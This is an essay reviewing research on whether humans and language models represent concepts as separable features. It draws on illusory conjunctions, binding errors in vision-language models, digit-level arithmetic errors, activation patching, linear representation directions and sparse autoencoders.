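A wrong answer can resemble the right one even if neither is built from features. An error that combines the colour of one object with the shape of another is much harder to explain without features. In an illusory conjunction, for example, someone glimpses a red X and a green O and reports a green X.

Treisman and Schmidt (1982) made these errors famous. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of their experiments. People briefly saw three coloured letters between two black digits. They had to report the digits, then say whether a target, such as a red N, had been there. One kind of display had no red N but had a green N, a red X and a blue S, so people could create the target by combining the red of the X with the N. In another, the X was brown instead of red. People wrongly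 reported the target 35% of the time with the first kind and 22% with the second.

This difference is weaker evidence than it seems. The green N and the red X each differ from the target in one property. If each item that close has an independent 22% chance of being mistaken for the target, people will make a false report on $1 - 0.78^2$, or 39%, of displays with two such items. Distance alone therefore predicts slightly more errors than people made.

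Prinzmetal's own experiment avoids this problem. Twelve people looked for a plus sign among two rows of circles shown for about 80 milliseconds. Some displays without a plus contained one vertical and one horizontal line, in separate circles. Others contained two lines with the same orientation. Each line is half of a plus, so on average the individual items were equally close to the target in both kinds of display. Yet people reported a plus 18.5% of the time when the lines could form one, and only 6% when they couldn't.

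People reported more pluses when the vertical and horizontal lines were in the same row of circles (22%) than when they were in different rows (15%), even though the lines were equally far apart in both cases. This suggests that people weren't just checking whether they had seen both kinds of line. Five people also mentioned, without being asked, that they had seen more pluses or lines than the instructions allowed for.

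Researchers also need to allow for guessing. Henderson and McClelland (2020) did this in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, where people saw two letters in different colours, drawn from four. Someone who guesses will name one of the two absent colours twice as often as the other letter's colour. If people name an absent colour on 10% of trials, guessing explains reports of the other letter's colour on 5%, and only the excess counts as illusory conjunctions. A similarity space of single objects doesn't predict any excess. It may make green easier to mistake for red than for blue, but it does so whether or not a red letter is nearby.

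Researchers disagree widely about why people make these errors. Treisman thought that attention joins the properties of an object and that errors occur when attention is spread too thinly. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that the original test of attention had also changed other things, such as how long people saw the display. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of the errors to crowding, in which closely spaced objects interfere with each other. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes some to the difficulty of the whole task. On all these accounts, people can get the letter right and take the colour from somewhere else.

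Educated guessing is a more serious possibility. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* (2026) discusses findings that people who attribute a property to the wrong object in memory tests are often unsure, and may be choosing something they remember from the display. But *The eye that binds* found more swaps for the letter people reported first, even though they were more accurate and confident about that letter.

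### Do vision-language models swap properties?

Factorial arrangement can cause swaps directly. Suppose a model represents a scene by adding together the vectors for its objects. If a change of colour is the same shift for every shape, then

$$v_{\text{red square}} + v_{\text{blue circle}} = v_{\text{blue square}} + v_{\text{red circle}}$$

The two scenes have the same total, so the total doesn't show which colour went with which shape. If each combination of colour and shape had its own axis, the totals would differ. Keeping track of which properties belong together is called the binding problem. Real models don't simply add everything up, but they could still lose some of this information.

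*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a task from human psychology. In the easy version, the models looked for a green circle among red circles. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each version used 1,000 images, each with 4 to 50 distractors. The models were always right in the easy version. In the hard version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number of objects grew.

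Every distractor in both versions differs from the target in exactly one property, so distance from the target doesn't explain the result. But the tasks also differed in whether the models had to combine two properties. For the easy prompt, they only had to check whether anything was green.

The researchers also asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because a model that mixes up their properties could report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets. This may be because they swapped properties between objects, but the researchers counted every correction a description needed, not just swaps. Objects in a triplet also resemble one another, so a similarity account would predict more errors too. The counting task has the same problem.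 Models did best when every object had a different colour and shape, but any account would predict that identical objects are the easiest to confuse.

A better test was to split up the picture. GPT-4v listed all the features of three pairs of objects correctly 85% of the time when the pairs shared one image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. Splitting the picture leaves the objects as similar to each other as before, but removes other objects from which a model could take the wrong property.

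Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models must represent shared properties, because a model with a dedicated representation for every combination would have no separate properties to mix up. But a model that never swaps properties may still have features. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that shared features lead to binding errors only under particular encoding schemes.

The evidence from inside a model is more direct. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) measured how similar Qwen2.5-VL's internal representations of single coloured shapes were. These similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with an ideal pattern in which objects that share only a colour or only a shape are moderately similar, and 0.63 with one in which each combination of colour and shape is unrelated to the rest. When the model searched a scene, it also directed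 most of its attention to distractors that shared a property with the target.

The similarity of two objects can be measured as the dot product of their vectors. If objects that share only color or only shape were exactly halfway in similarity between objects that share both and objects that share neither, the steps from red to blue would be exactly parallel for every shape. A close match to this pattern is therefore good evidence for a factorial arrangement. It isn't evidence for separable components, because rotating the space leaves all the similarities unchanged.

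Swaps can occur even when a model hasn't misread a colour or a shape. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that models track objects using labels based on position rather than appearance, and traced binding errors to failures of this system. Consistent with this, Haputhanthri and colleagues eliminated binding errors by training models to point to objects one at a time, giving the coordinates of each.

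### From red squares to domestic cats

It is much less clear that models split word meanings into separate features, as they can with colour and shape. Any shape can have any colour, so a model has to determine which colour goes with which shape in each picture. Cats, however, are domesticated in nearly all the text a model is trained on. The model could therefore learn "cat" as a single point and still represent colour and shape separately when it processes a picture.

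*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes giving an attribute to the wrong object from reporting an object that isn't there. The second error doesn't require a failure to bind attributes to objects. A model that calls a lone cat a lion has made this second kind of error, because the picture contains no other animal from which it could have taken the property "wild".

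A fairer comparison would use two animals. If a model is shown a dog and a puma and swaps the features "domesticated" and "wild", it should output "wolf" and "cat". It might also output "wolf" for the dog just because pumas and wolves appear in similar texts, but that should not make it more likely to output "cat" for the puma at the same time. The feature account predicts that the two errors will occur together more often than their separate rates imply. Among people's errors of meaning, the closest example of such a swap is still the drawing of a swan with four legs, which a space of points can explain.

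## What the errors of intact models have shown: numbers, facts and synonyms

Digits combine as freely as colours and shapes do, so 833, 823 and 633 are all ordinary numbers. This makes arithmetic a better place than animal names to look for separate parts. It is also where researchers have most successfully inferred an undamaged model's internals from its errors.

### Wrong by a digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from two ideas about how a model might represent a number. The model might represent it as a quantity, like a point on a number line. Noise would then make its totals slightly too high or too low, so the answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, might come out as 831 or 834. Or the model might represent each digit separately, in which case an error in one digit would produce an answer such as 823 or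 633. Before any errors are observed, the two ideas therefore give opposite predictions about which of these wrong answers are more likely.

The language model Llama 3 8B attempted 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers missed the correct total by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the errors had spread smoothly around the correct total, no more than about a tenth of them would have been such multiples. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made mostly the same kind of error when it added fifteen numbers.

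Llama 3 has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so it produces a three-digit answer in a single step rather than digit by digit. It outputs 823 rather than 833 much as a model might output "lion" rather than "cat". It gets roughly half of sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and it can't be recalling memorised totals, because there are about 10¹⁴ such sums.

However, a child who forgets to carry a one is also wrong by 10 or 100, so these errors might come from the adding and not from the way the model represents numbers. In Levy and Geva's second task, which involved no adding, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, a gap of several hundred should be much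 easier to detect than a gap of a few units, but the model did slightly worse on the larger gap.

This is strong evidence against a number line, but not against every similarity space. In some other space, 823 and 633 could both be close to 833 while 834 is further away. A model that mistook numbers for their near neighbours in that space would make the same errors. The errors were still useful, because Levy and Geva could use them to decide what structure to look for inside the model.

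### Reading a digit and flipping it

They looked for it with circular probes. A circular probe converts a hidden state into a point on a flat surface, and training pushes the point for digit *t* towards

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\big)$$

Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number as a position on a clock face with ten hours. One probe reads the hundreds, another the tens and another the units. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average, from the third layer on, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which, unlike Llama 3 8B, uses a separate token for each digit.

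The same method mostly scored below 20% in other bases, and below 1% when it used a single circle for all 2,000 values. These comparisons matter because we could learn little about the model from a probe that worked equally well in every base. Base 5 did better than most, as expected, because the last digit of a number in base 10 determines its last digit in base 5.

On the clock face, 3 is next to 2 and 4, and 9 is next to 0, so digits also aren't all-or-nothing properties like "domesticated". A number seems to be a combination of parts, but some values of each part are more alike than others.

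To test whether the model uses this arrangement, Levy and Geva reversed the two directions that a probe reads. This should move a digit to the opposite side of the clock, adding or subtracting 5. If the tens digit is flipped in "375 + 0 =", for example, the model should answer 325. They tried this at the third layer for every number from 0 to 999.

| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
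|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a straight line representing the number's size was right less than 1% of the time. So the digit code clearly has some effect on the answer. But a cleanly separable component would allow an edit to change one digit as intended and leave the others alone, and at least 85% of the edits failed to do this.

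The percentages in the "close" column also can't be compared directly. If "close" means within one step of the intended digit, a random answer would be close about 20% of the time for the hundreds but only about 0.3% of the time for the units. The 50% for units would then be much further above chance than the 47% for hundreds.

The edit was crude, which may account for some of the failures. After reversing the two directions, Levy and Geva multiplied them by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suspect that some information had already left the edited position before the third layer. They also warn that the digit code may be only one of several redundant codes, in which case the model could recover the original number from one they hadn't edited.

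### A last digit and a rough size

Research on how models add supports that warning. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained an existing language model, GPT-2-XL, on sums of two numbers up to 260, then used Fourier analysis to split its scores for the possible answers into waves. A wave with a period of 10 raises the score of every number with the right last digit, while one with a period of several hundred raises the score of every number of roughly the right size. The model's answer is the number with the highest score when all the waves are added together.

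They then removed long or short waves from the model's attention modules, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and from its MLP modules, which process the information at each position.

| What they removed | Accuracy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | |
| Long waves from MLP modules | 35.9% | Off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit right |
| Short waves from attention modules | 78.4% | Off by less than 6, with the size about right |

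Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition from scratch, without the usual training on text. It got 94.4% of sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Levy and Geva expected this error from a number line, and the network, which had no prominent short waves, seems to represent size only roughly. This control shows that both kinds of error occur and that they go with different internals.

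*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the code for numbers in three other models as a helix. A number's position combines one part that grows steadily with the number's size and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In GPT-J, replacing a number's hidden state with the fitted helix raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state and 3.1 for a smooth curve without circles.

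GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, in which the model turns the helix into scores. The scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. A slight bias towards smaller numbers makes the error more often 10 too low. A missed carry could also produce an answer that is 10 too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59, where the 1 carried from 6 + 9 is left out. But if missed carries were the cause, the units of the two numbers should add up to 10 or more whenever the answer is 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common with these errors than with others.

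The similarity view explains these errors very well if the space has this shape. Suppose all four circles have a radius of 1, and ignore the straight part. Then 85 and 95 are only 0.62 apart, because they coincide on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But 94 is 2.4 away from 95, and is on the opposite side of the circle with period 2. A small slip from 95 would therefore lead to 85. The real circles are larger for longer periods, which narrows the gap between these two distances. A helix is a factorial arrangement, because adding 10 to any number turns each circle by the same amount. But the distances in the helix explain the errors whether or not the model reads the circles separately.

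The helix and the waves also suggest another explanation of Levy and Geva's errors, in which the model tracks the last digit exactly and the size of the number roughly, but has no separate tens and hundreds digits. The finding that 80% of wrong answers had one wrong digit doesn't rule this out, because an answer that is off by exactly 10 differs from the right one in a single digit about nine times out of ten. Totals such as 403 would be a better test. A model with only a last digit and a rough size should answer 393 about as often as 413, while a model with a separate clock for the tens should answer 413 or 493.

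In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the tens and hundreds are separate. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depended on the digits in one position, then copied the activity of those neurons from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the neurons for the units from the second sum into the first gave 573, which has the hundreds and tens of the first answer and the units of the second. A blend of the two quantities would have been between 578 and 773.

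The swap produced exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, it did so 15% to 33.5% of the time. These results use whichever cut-off for choosing neurons worked best, and the groups were large, averaging about 60% of the neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B. The main tests avoided carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues copied in units that should have produced a carry, the model mostly changed the units and left the tens alone. So the digits seem to be separable to a useful extent, and some other part of the model seems to handle carries.

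### The same errors from other causes

Another paper from the same group, *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), shows that a model can get one digit wrong for a reason that has little to do with how it represents numbers. The models studied, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, write an answer one digit at a time from the left. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens produce a carry. Four and five make nine, so the tens produce a carry only if the units do. A model that looks only one digit ahead cannot determine this, and may write 302 instead of 402.

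This explanation correctly predicts which sums will go wrong. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, and did well otherwise. The overall accuracy is weaker evidence than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They calculated that a model that worked this way would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they observed. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%.

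The answer 302 has one wrong digit and is off by 100, so it would fit Levy and Geva's data. This makes it risky to infer a number code from errors alone, as Zhou and colleagues did for models whose internals they couldn't inspect. All the errors they recorded from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, and they took this as a sign that those models use the same waves. But *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes addition errors in frontier models to mistakes in carrying and to misaligned digits, where the model adds digits from different places.

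Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, looked more closely for the source of an error. They asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count, the typical one after 50 items. Some of the wrong answers were off by exactly 100. To test whether models dropped the hundred while writing the number, Dai and Fan also asked for the answer in words and as separate digits. Of the seven models that followed these formats, only Gemini 3.7 Flash made the error. Beyond its limit, it was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers with ordinary numbers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. The model therefore lost the hundred before it wrote its final answer, though possibly in the written reasoning that came first.

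They also found that a probe could read a count from the last position of the prompt in six open-weight models. Changing the value the probe read almost never changed the answer, but copying in the whole hidden state from another prompt did. This is why Levy and Geva's modest intervention is stronger evidence than their accurate probes.

Models don't always learn the digit code, either. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe could identify a number's last digit 84% of the time in models trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11% of the time, about chance, in models trained on three-digit addition. A good code also doesn't guarantee good arithmetic. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that improving a model's periodic number code did not stop its accuracy from collapsing when the numbers had more digits than those in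 training.

### Right meaning, wrong language

Among words, the closest parallel to the digits of a number is probably the combination of a concept and a language, because almost any everyday concept can appear in any language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents the two separately when it translates single words. They used activation patching, copying a hidden state from one prompt into another. They could change either the concept or the language without changing the other, depending on which layer they patched.

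If a model translating "cat" into French handles language and meaning separately, getting only the language wrong should produce Spanish "gato" (cat), and getting only the meaning wrong should produce French "chien" (dog). Spanish "perro" (dog) requires both errors, so the product rule for double errors should apply to it. A similarity space could also put "gato" and "chien" near French "chat" (cat), but it gives no reason to expect the product rule.

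These are good predictions, but they concern errors that the model makes by itself. In the patching experiment, the model produced the wrong word because it was given a hidden state from another prompt. The experiment is good evidence that concept and language can be separated under that intervention, but it does not show whether ordinary slips into another language happen in the same way.

### The capital of the wrong country

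Factual errors could have a similar explanation. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several parts of the model contribute independently to the answer and the model adds their contributions together. Some parts raise the scores of facts about the subject, such as "Rome" and "Italy", whatever the question is, while others raise the scores of all answers of the right type, here the names of countries. The model answers "Italy" because both kinds of contribution raise its score.

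An invented example shows how this could lead to a wrong capital. For "The capital of Australia is", suppose the relation adds 3 points to Canberra and Wellington, because both are capitals, and nothing to Sydney. Suppose the subject adds 3 points to Canberra and Sydney, and 2 to Wellington, because New Zealand often appears alongside Australia. If these are the only possible answers, the softmax gives:

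| What contributes | Canberra | Wellington | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Relation only | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Subject only | 42% | 16% | 42% |

When the correct answer is Canberra, a model that has lost the contribution of the subject, Australia, is likely to name another country's capital, such as Wellington, while one that has lost the contribution of the relation, "capital of", is likely to name another Australian city, such as Sydney. The similarity view can explain either answer, since both cities are close to Canberra in meaning. But it doesn't explain why a weak contribution from the subject should lead to the first error and a weak contribution from the relation to the second.

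Chughtai and colleagues traced what different parts of the model add to the scores, but did not sort its wrong answers. A test of the errors would have to measure both contributions for many questions and use them to predict which kind of mistake the model makes on each. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) tries a similar test with numbers. It checks whether the sums that a model gets wrong tend to contain numbers that a probe also misreads, and suggests that the quality of the representations affects a model's arithmetic.

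### A speech recogniser that writes synonyms

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Meets ELF*, report errors that look like very good evidence about meaning. Their system transcribes English speech, and it sometimes writes "commenced" for "begun", "recalled" for "remembered", or "irrespective" for "regardless". The words in each pair have similar meanings but sound quite different, so similar sound alone can't explain the errors. Li and colleagues argue that the system must have determined the meaning before choosing the word.

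The system works on the whole sentence at once instead of choosing words one at a time. It starts with random numbers, gradually turns them into a set of vectors guided by the recording, and converts the vectors to tokens only at the end. It learns to match vectors supplied by another network, which was trained on text. The vectors for "begun" and "commenced" are therefore probably close together, so a small error could turn one word into the other.

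Such errors are a minority of the 4,094 substitutions that the smallest version of the system made on the test recordings. About 70% were misspellings or wrong forms, such as "circumcession" for "circumvention". Li and colleagues don't give a count for synonyms.

They do offer evidence that the errors come from small misses in vector space. For 100 badly garbled transcripts, they compared the system's final vectors with those for the correct sentence and those for the sentence it actually wrote. The average cosine similarity was 0.545 to the correct sentence and 0.656 to the wrong one. For 50 good transcripts, the figures were 0.619 and 0.620. But the system derives its words from those vectors, so they would normally be closer to what it wrote than to what it should have written. When a transcript is nearly right, the two sentences are nearly the same, so the similarities should be too.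 The comparison would therefore probably come out this way whatever caused the errors. It also gives no separate result for synonyms.

More convincingly, the system could recover the words almost perfectly when it was given the correct vectors. The errors therefore seem to come from converting sound to vectors rather than vectors to words. This supports Li and colleagues' view of where the errors arise, but it doesn't show whether the vectors have meaningful parts.

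The system might also be predicting words from context. One of the sentences was "remain divine regardless of opinion", and few words other than "regardless" and "irrespective" would fit the gap. Li and colleagues designed their training method because a text model of this kind tends to complete a sentence from context without using the recording. So the system could produce a synonym even if it had extracted very little of the missing word's meaning from the sound.

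Their German-to-English translation system made similar substitutions, such as "security technology" for "safety technology". German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so this substitution may come from ambiguity in the original rather than from a slip between neighbouring vectors.

Even if meaning causes all these errors, synonyms are a poor test of whether meanings are built from features. "Begun" and "commenced" differ mainly in how formal they are, so there is hardly any semantic feature the system could have lost. Accounts based on features, a network of whole concepts or a similarity space would all predict "commenced" as one of the most likely mistakes.

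With 833, by contrast, 834 is a likelier mistake than 633 if the model represents numbers on a line, and a less likely one if it represents each digit separately. For a similar test with words, researchers would need to choose two possible wrong answers in advance. One would be close to the right word but differ from it in several properties, and the other would be further away but differ in only one. Such pairs are hard to find because words that share most of their properties usually appear in similar texts.

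## Whether changing one internal feature produces the predicted error

Researchers can edit a model's hidden state instead of waiting for it to make an informative mistake. If the model builds meanings from features, reversing a "domesticated" component while it is naming a dog should produce "wolf", even if "cat" is closer to "dog". Levy and Geva ran this kind of test on numbers by flipping digits. To run it on words, researchers first have to find a component that represents a semantic feature.

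### Properties as directions

Most of them look for a direction, because of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of it. One is about measuring a property with a probe, and another is about changing it by intervening on the hidden state. Both were described earlier, but here the intervention must also leave other properties alone. In the third, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for which representations count as the same.

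Park and colleagues proved that the three versions are connected, at least for properties that can vary freely of each other. Being domesticated and being feline roughly meet this condition, since "cat", "lion", "dog" and "wolf" cover all four combinations. Suppose the output vectors for all domestic and wild pairs differ in the same direction. That direction then works as a probe for the property. To change the property, however, one needs a vector *t* that satisfies

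$$t\cdot(u_{\text{wolf}}-u_{\text{dog}})>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\cdot(u_{\text{cat}}-u_{\text{dog}})=0$$

Adding *t* to the last hidden state raises the odds of "wolf" over "dog" but does not change the odds of "cat" over "dog".

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect directions in a model's hidden states. If unobserved properties such as tense or topic generate the text, a model that learns to predict the next token should develop hidden states that are roughly weighted sums of the log-probabilities of those properties. The theory assumes that separate properties generate the text, so it can't show that word meanings have such properties.

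### The parallelogram of word analogies

According to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson suggested in 1973 that people solve "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by starting at "goat" and taking the same step that leads from "rat" to "pig". The two steps are parallel and equal in length, so the four words form a parallelogram. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues tested this theory on a large collection of analogies that people had made up. The parallelogram tended to predict the most popular answers, but simple rules based on similarity explained the full range of answers better.

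Parallelograms can appear without anyone designing them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes an artificial vocabulary in which each word is a combination of eight yes-or-no attributes. Analogies emerge from the statistics of this vocabulary, but they can disappear when some attributes matter much more than others, as some do in real text. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that for four items with two features, any space of the smallest size that represents the features exactly must contain a parallelogram. Trained models don't represent features exactly, so the paper explains their parallelograms by the statistics of which words occur together.

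Park and colleagues tested whether pairs of words that differ in the same property also differ in the same direction among the output vectors of LLaMA-2 7B. For each of 27 properties, they estimated the direction from all the word pairs except the one they were testing, then checked whether that pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the properties, the real pairs were much better aligned with the direction than 100,000 random pairs of words were. This method doesn't involve picking the nearest word, so it avoids the flaw that Linzen found in the usual analogy test.

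The exception was the step from a thing to one of its parts, which fits the earlier point that losing a feature would not turn "cat" into "whiskers". The 26 successes are limited evidence about semantic features, because most concern word endings, capital letters or the choice of language. Only a handful, such as male and female or small and big, involve semantic features.

### Turning a king into a queen

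Park and colleagues also used these directions to change the model's output. They gave it the phrase "Long live the", which naturally continues with "king", and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector to the last hidden state.

| Amount added | Words among the five most likely, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen, lady, king |
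| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |

The model produced the word that differs from "king" in one property, as the feature account predicts. In a wider set of contexts, the same push raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", so it didn't affect capitalisation. In this example it does have some effect on capitalisation, because "queen" overtakes "Queen" between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger pushes also bring in "lady" and "woman", which are female but not royal, so someone who tried only large pushes might conclude that the vector also removes royalty.

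Scoring is the only step after the last hidden state, so the positions of the output vectors determine the effect of the push. The result shows a factorial arrangement, but it can't show that the model computes with gender separately. The formula for *t* accounts for any rotation or skew of the space, so the push would work just as well in the rotated code for the four animals, which has no number for "domestic". To learn whether the model uses a property separately, researchers have to push at an earlier layer and let the later layers process the change.

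### Categories inside categories

Being an animal has no natural opposite, so a pair like "king" and "queen" isn't available. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, gave such properties a vector with a length as well as a direction. The vector for "animal" should have the same product with the output vector of every animal word. They then derived a rule for categories inside other categories:

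$$v_{\text{animal}}\cdot(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}})=0$$

Under the proposed rule, the part of a model's "mammal" vector that goes beyond "animal" is at right angles to the "animal" vector. If this is right, a model could lose "mammal" and keep "animal", much as patients with semantic dementia do. Results from Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, were consistent with the rule. When Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the work, they also compared the vectors with shuffled ones and reported that the cosines between the real vectors reflect distances in WordNet's hierarchy.

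A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the same right angles turn up practically everywhere, including places where there is no hierarchy. Arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose every word has its own axis, as in a crude version of holistic concepts, and output vectors have length 1. Any 20 words can then be called a category, with their average as the category's vector. The dot product of that vector with itself is 1/20, and so is its dot product with the average of any five of the words. The category's vector is therefore at a right angle to the difference between the two averages, even if the 20 words have nothing in common. This makes the right angles poor evidence for features unless they are much rarer in random groups of words.

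*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchy is real but attributes it to word co-occurrence. In word2vec, the strongest patterns of variation separate broad branches of WordNet, and weaker ones separate finer branches. The same arrangement appears in language models, and it doesn't require exact right angles. This is close to what Saxe and colleagues found in their small networks, and supporters of the similarity view can easily accept it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the right-angle method only works for concepts written as a single token, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player.

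### Moving a word along one scale moves it along others

Many properties come in degrees. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in three sizes of the model Gemma 3. They had ratings of 301 words from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. To find the direction for a scale, they subtracted one word's input vector from the other's in each of ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences.

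A word's position along these directions matched the human ratings fairly well, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. But the directions overlapped, with cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 for many pairs, and the overlap was greatest between scales on which people also give similar ratings (a correlation of 0.76). Three components captured 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, compared with the 11% or so expected if the scales were unrelated.

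They then shifted the vectors for individual words. For example, they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The shift also made the model more likely to answer "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the size of this side effect was proportional to the cosine between the two scales. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the probability of the answer shifted by about 10 percentage points on average.

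Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment inside Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 360 words and 32 scales. They shifted the hidden states at a layer 30% or 50% of the way through the model, and only at the positions of the word being judged. The later layers had to carry the change from that word to the answer, so this is better evidence that the model uses these directions. The side effects again followed the cosines. They were much smaller in the larger model, but the intended effect was also about ten times smaller. The larger model therefore seems to respond less to shifts in general, rather than to represent the properties more separately.

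These results count against treating each scale as a separable component. They don't rule out more basic separable components, because "beautiful" and "kind" could both contain "good" along with something of their own. A test would be to remove the good–bad direction from both scales before pushing along either one. Kozlowski and colleagues tried a transformation from Park's group that removes overlaps of this kind throughout the space, and the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%, so the shared part seems to belong to what the words mean.

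Neither study describes a comparison with random directions, although scales with cosines near zero partly serve that purpose. More importantly, the model could only choose between two opposites, so it could not produce a wrong name.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

For properties without convenient opposites, researchers can train a probe on human ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) describes a set of ratings collected by Binder and colleagues, in which people rated 535 words on 65 properties, such as how large something is or how happy it makes people feel. The probe learns a weight for each number in the model's hidden state, so that the weighted sum of those numbers predicts the rating.

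With 5,120 numbers per hidden state and only 535 words, a probe can fit almost any ratings perfectly, even shuffled ones. Researchers therefore have to test it on words it wasn't trained on, and they usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes without regularisation favour features that prove unfaithful when researchers intervene on them. Even a regularised probe can partly detect something that is only correlated with its target. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly be a probe for men. Similarly, a probe for "domesticated" might partly detect farms.

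A sparse autoencoder doesn't need ratings. It learns to rebuild the hidden state *h* from a long list of parts, most of which are inactive at any time:

$$a=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e), \qquad \hat h=W_d\,a+b_d$$

The list *a* records how active each part is, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one part. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

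The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. One part may then be active for felines and another for pets, and a researcher can check this by looking at the words that activate each part most.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) used this method to look for parts of the model that track human ratings of how people experience what words refer to. Some parts matched the ratings better than the model's answers did. That is encouraging for the search for semantic features inside models. But it also means that the answers don't simply follow those parts, so a part can match human ratings closely without much affecting the model's answers.

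### Do the parts belong to the model or to the method?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders, which divide a model's activity into parts, on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 parts on Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both versions. They concluded that the parts are a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a list of the features it really uses.

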